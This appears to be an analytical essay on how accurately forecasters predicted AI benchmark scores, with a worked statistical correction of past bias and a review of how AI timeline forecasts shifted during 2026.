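- Exam scores and general AI depend on the same kind of progress.

The evidence of bias is fairly strong for some groups and absent for others. The XPT's superforecasters were too low on all three tests, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd of July 2022 were about right for the following year. Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared progress with AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They measured progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace and later revised that figure to about 75%.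 Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that by August 2025 AI might complete eight-hour software tasks half the time. Progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but AI remained well short of that level, and he moved his AGI timeline later.

By 2025, forecasters had not fully corrected their tendency to underestimate benchmark scores. LEAP's experts gave a median forecast of 75% on FrontierMath for the end of 2030. The record had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

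The same panel produced the 2050 date for general AI, which is a reason to suspect that a common error affected both forecasts. One XPT superforecaster recalled that many colleagues saw recent AI progress as hype of the kind that had ended in disappointment before. That belief would lead a forecaster to predict lower MATH scores and a later date for general AI. But Epoch AI points out that some people have late dates because they think benchmarks measure little of what matters, even though they expect fast gains on them. A miss on MATH gives these people no reason to change their dates.

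The fourth premise is the hardest to test, but one case shows how a benchmark can directly distort a general forecast. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report about transformative AI. Cotra was roughly right about spending, but she assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 4 and the second by about 240. Her figure came mainly from a study of AlexNet, an early image-recognition system, and researchers had already found most of the easy improvements on that task.

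In the XPT, participants' accuracy on near-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risk. This is weak evidence against using near-term accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to believe, because most of the 38 settled questions were not about AI and the long-run estimates were about risk rather than timing. Someone can expect general AI soon and think it will be safe. A more direct check is due in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute will settle whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered.

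### A worked correction

The percentiles at which past outcomes fell in a forecaster's distributions can show whether the forecaster should raise the median, widen the interval or do both. If each forecast is treated as a bell curve, its percentile can be converted to the number of standard deviations the outcome fell above or below the median. For a calibrated forecaster, these numbers average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. An average well above 0 calls for a higher median, and a standard deviation well above 1 calls for wider intervals.

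| Forecasts | Percentiles of the outcomes | Distance from the median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, three tests | 91, 93, 80 | +1.3, +1.5, +0.8 | +1.2 |
| XPT AI experts, three tests | 79, 75, 57 | +0.8, +0.7, +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Steinhardt, MATH and MMLU in 2023 | 41, 66 | −0.2, +0.4 | +0.1 |

The outcomes were all above the superforecasters' medians by similar amounts, which suggests that those medians should have been higher. Outcomes fell on both sides of Steinhardt's medians, so his forecasts needed no change. The 2021 Hypermind crowd needed higher medians and wider intervals on the language benchmarks, where both outcomes were above its 90% intervals, but it needed neither change on the vision benchmarks.

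Three results are little to go on, especially if the same models produced them. When n results have a correlation of r with one another, their average carries as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent results. If r is 0.7, which is a guess, three tests carry as much information as 3/2.4 = 1.25 independent ones, and a hundred tests carry only as much as 1.4. A calibrated forecaster would have an average distance of +1.2 or more about 2% of the time if the three results were independent, and about 9% of the time if r were 0.7. A shared cause also makes the results more alike, so the similarity of the superforecasters' three results does not show that their intervals were wide enough.

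A sensible correction therefore uses only part of the past error. Suppose that, before seeing any results, one expected a group's bias to be about half a standard deviation in either direction. The best estimate of the bias is then the average observed error multiplied by 0.25/(0.25 + 1/N), where N is the equivalent number of independent results. The multiplier is 0.43 if N is 3 and 0.24 if N is 1.25.

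Applying this to LEAP's dates requires a correction in years. The experts' lower quartile, median and upper quartile are 13, 24 and 39 years after 2026. The ratios between successive figures are roughly equal, and one standard deviation corresponds to multiplying or dividing the wait by about 2.3. The table corrects each LEAP group by the past error of its XPT counterpart and assumes the same spread for both.

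| Median date for general AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's forecast | 2050 | 2047 |
| Corrected by the whole past error | 2041 | 2034 |
| Corrected in part, if the three tests were independent | 2046 | 2040 |
| Corrected in part, if their correlation was 0.7 | 2048 | 2043 |

Under the last assumption, the exam record moves the dates by only two to four years. Even this may be too much, because it assumes that an error about a test two years away carries over in full to a date decades away, and that LEAP's panelists had not already adjusted for the earlier misses.

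### One cause behind several scores

This calculation depends heavily on how strongly benchmark results move together. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* provides some evidence on this. It examines four measures of AI capability and finds that progress sped up on three of them, including an index of mathematics benchmarks and METR's time horizon. All three accelerations were apparently caused by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. A forecaster who failed to foresee them would have missed on all three measures because of a single mistake.

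The same correlation means there are fewer separate errors, but it also makes each one more relevant to general AI. If scores in mathematics, programming and computer use rise together, the tests probably measure something broader than skill at each one. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmarks in the 2025 AI Digest survey may reflect a single underlying capability. But a program can score all of these tasks, so the correlation is little evidence about work that no program can check.

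### How far to change a forecast

After seeing the crowd's forecasts in 2021, Steinhardt began to expect faster progress in AI generally. In 2023, he stressed in *AI forecasting two years in* the value of considering "other" options, meaning sources of progress that a forecaster has not thought of. This is a good argument for leaving more room for fast progress, because forecasters can list known obstacles more easily than methods nobody has tried.

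Cotra made the strongest case for expecting further surprises. Writing in Planned Obsolescence in 2023, she argued that experts and superforecasters were still greatly underestimating the cost of the largest training runs, which is an input to progress. XPT participants expected a cost of around $100 million to $180 million in 2030, while she thought it would probably pass $1 billion by 2025 and bring another leap in ability. Her argument was better than one based only on past errors because it named a cause that people could check separately. Forecasts of exam scores for 2024 did remain too low, at least among the superforecasters.

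Lifland was more cautious, although his MATH forecast had been among the worst. When a reader suggested in 2022 that the misses should make everyone expect human-level AI sooner, he replied that a few data points did not justify a large change in expectations. An earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions had found weak evidence that the crowd expected too much progress. He considered MATH and MMLU more relevant than the average question, but not enough to outweigh that analysis.

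Lifland still moved his even-chance date for transformative AI from about 2060 to about 2050, and raised his chance of its arriving by 2036 from a little over 10% to about 20%. On a question closer to MATH, when AI would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, he moved his date forward 14 years, from 2047 to 2033, but AI reached that standard eight years earlier, in 2025. He admitted that he had no clear method for turning a benchmark surprise into a date for general AI and was adjusting by intuition.

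The same reader also decided to rely less on detailed reasoning about AI and more on how long technical challenges have usually taken. That approach gave a median of roughly 35 years, later than Lifland's revised date. Repeated errors can therefore be a reason to distrust a forecasting method but not to expect faster progress.

Sempere doubts that exam questions can teach forecasters much about general AI. Forecasters build skill by making and checking many predictions, which they can't do for events decades away. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. A later study found reasonable accuracy 25 years ahead, but it covered political variables that change slowly. Human-level AI also has no single definition. One of Sempere's colleagues knew of at least five, so two people with the same expectations can give different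 dates.

His objections apply to any correction to a distant forecast, including one that moves the date later. But he does not recommend giving up on forecasting, because alternatives such as scenario planning may assume even more about what will happen. He suggests asking several overlapping questions about the same vague idea and combining the answers.

Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, accepts that benchmark scores may rise quickly but expects general effects to take much longer. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. Erdil sees no existing trend that implies full automation within two or three years. He also doubts that AI systems could bring it about by improving their own software alone, and expects that skills people find easy will prove hard for AI agents. On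 Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, he and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu still predicted explosive economic growth, but only after about 2045.

An error in forecasting MATH scores does little to weaken Erdil's position, because he and Lifland disagree mainly about what a high score means. Evidence on that question comes from what AI does outside tests.

### Why a score may not carry over to work

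Most jobs resemble the laboratory trial more than an exam, because someone must notice a problem and describe it before anyone can solve it. Even benchmarks built to resemble jobs leave much of this out. Epoch AI notes that tasks in RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems, give quick feedback and seldom require parallel work, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

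Cotra gives a reason to think the gap could close quickly, at least in software. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she points out that most large projects consist of pieces that take days or weeks, which people already divide among teams. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and assign pieces to others, which might let them work on projects of any size. She doubts this would work fully, because splitting up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

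Mathematics is the clearest example of ability carrying over from tests. Todd had expected a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. But a proof can be checked as firmly as an exam answer, so test scores are more likely to be a good guide in mathematics than in other fields.

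Other evidence is mixed. In the laboratory trial, beginners gained little from models that had matched expert virologists on a written test. Second Thoughts, a website about AI, observed that the 65% figure for AI 2027 mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction. The scenario team estimated that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what they had predicted. Revenue was at 80% of the prediction and has since exceeded it. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, whereas most of LEAP's forecasters had expected about 4%. He also notes that, as he and most forecasters predicted, AI has not yet had a large effect on economic output or employment.

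The best evidence that scores carry over to ordinary work would come from randomized comparisons of people doing their jobs with and without AI, with predictions recorded beforehand. AI systems finishing whole projects that nobody designed as tests, at a lower cost than people could, would also be evidence. Revenue is useful but weaker evidence, because customers may pay for a tool that helps with only small parts of a job.

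### How forecasters moved their dates in 2026

LEAP's panel raised its expectations only slightly between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Both times, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters stayed within one point of their earlier rating, 15% raised it by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

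The Forecasting Research Institute does not attribute this change to past errors in forecasting exam scores. Some months earlier, when it discussed LEAP's low forecasts for a programming benchmark, it did warn that experts and superforecasters had underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU. Panelists did not give those errors as a reason for their dates.

Some of the panel's forecasts still implied a sharp slowdown. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so this forecast implies a doubling every 18 to 23 months, depending on when in 2030 AI reaches eight hours. METR's similar measure, which uses a 50% success rate, had been doubling about every six months. For the same eight-hour milestone, the superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037.

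The AI Futures Project moved much further. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, brought forward his date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, citing METR's time horizons and better coding agents. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their dates little in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), but they began to use company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers' work as evidence. They thought time horizons had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows how long a horizon an AI needs before it can replace programmers.

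The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

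Their main evidence was METR's study of Anthropic, not the history of exam forecasts. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says METR used a combined score from many tests, most with clear goals and checkable results. Since October 2025, the score of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about test difficulty gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed, which implies that AI multiplied the pace of progress by 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7.

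A speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw in their model but reached no firm conclusion. They also extended several recent trends, most of which pointed to a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

The speed at which test scores rose thus still played a central part in the biggest change of the year. In February, the same group had calculated that progress at 65% of the AI 2027 pace would put the scenario's final stage between late 2027 and mid-2029. By November, the group had returned to a forecast of 2027.

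Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are updating too quickly. METR's study covers only how fast AI is automating AI research, while people who forecast late dates for superintelligence mostly doubt the next step, from superhuman AI researchers to AI that surpasses experts in every field, because it may need data from outside AI research. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments caused some of the acceleration. If AI accounted for 40% of the extra speed instead of 80%, AI's speed multiplier would be about 1.4.

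His first point is hard to answer, and it restates the fourth premise. The November forecast for a superhuman AI researcher is much better supported than the forecast for AI that beats experts at nearly everything.

### Correcting a forecast

The record suggests some practical rules:

- Look up the current score before adjusting anything. Ignorance of existing models was the main reason that forecasts for the virology test were more than five years late.
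- Use past percentiles to choose the correction. The XPT's superforecasters needed higher medians. Lifland's wider record on Metaculus showed that the tails of his distributions were too short, which calls for wider intervals.
- Count the models behind a set of results, and not the benchmarks. GPT-4 was behind both the MATH and MMLU records of June 2023, so the two outcomes were worth little more than one.
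- Keep some probability for gains with no known cause. The 2021 crowd had no published MATH result from which to guess how much voting would help Minerva.
- Do not correct for the same surprise twice. The AI Digest survey's FrontierMath forecasts went from too low to too high after OpenAI announced o3's score.
- Change a general forecast only as far as the new evidence bears on it. Early in 2026, Cotra raised her forecast of METR's time horizon for the end of the year from 24 hours to more than 100, yet left her chance that AI would fully automate AI research by then at 10%.
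- Write down the probability of specific near-term results. Because the AI Futures Project's model had given less than 4% to the speed-up that METR's estimate implied, its authors could see at once that the model had failed.
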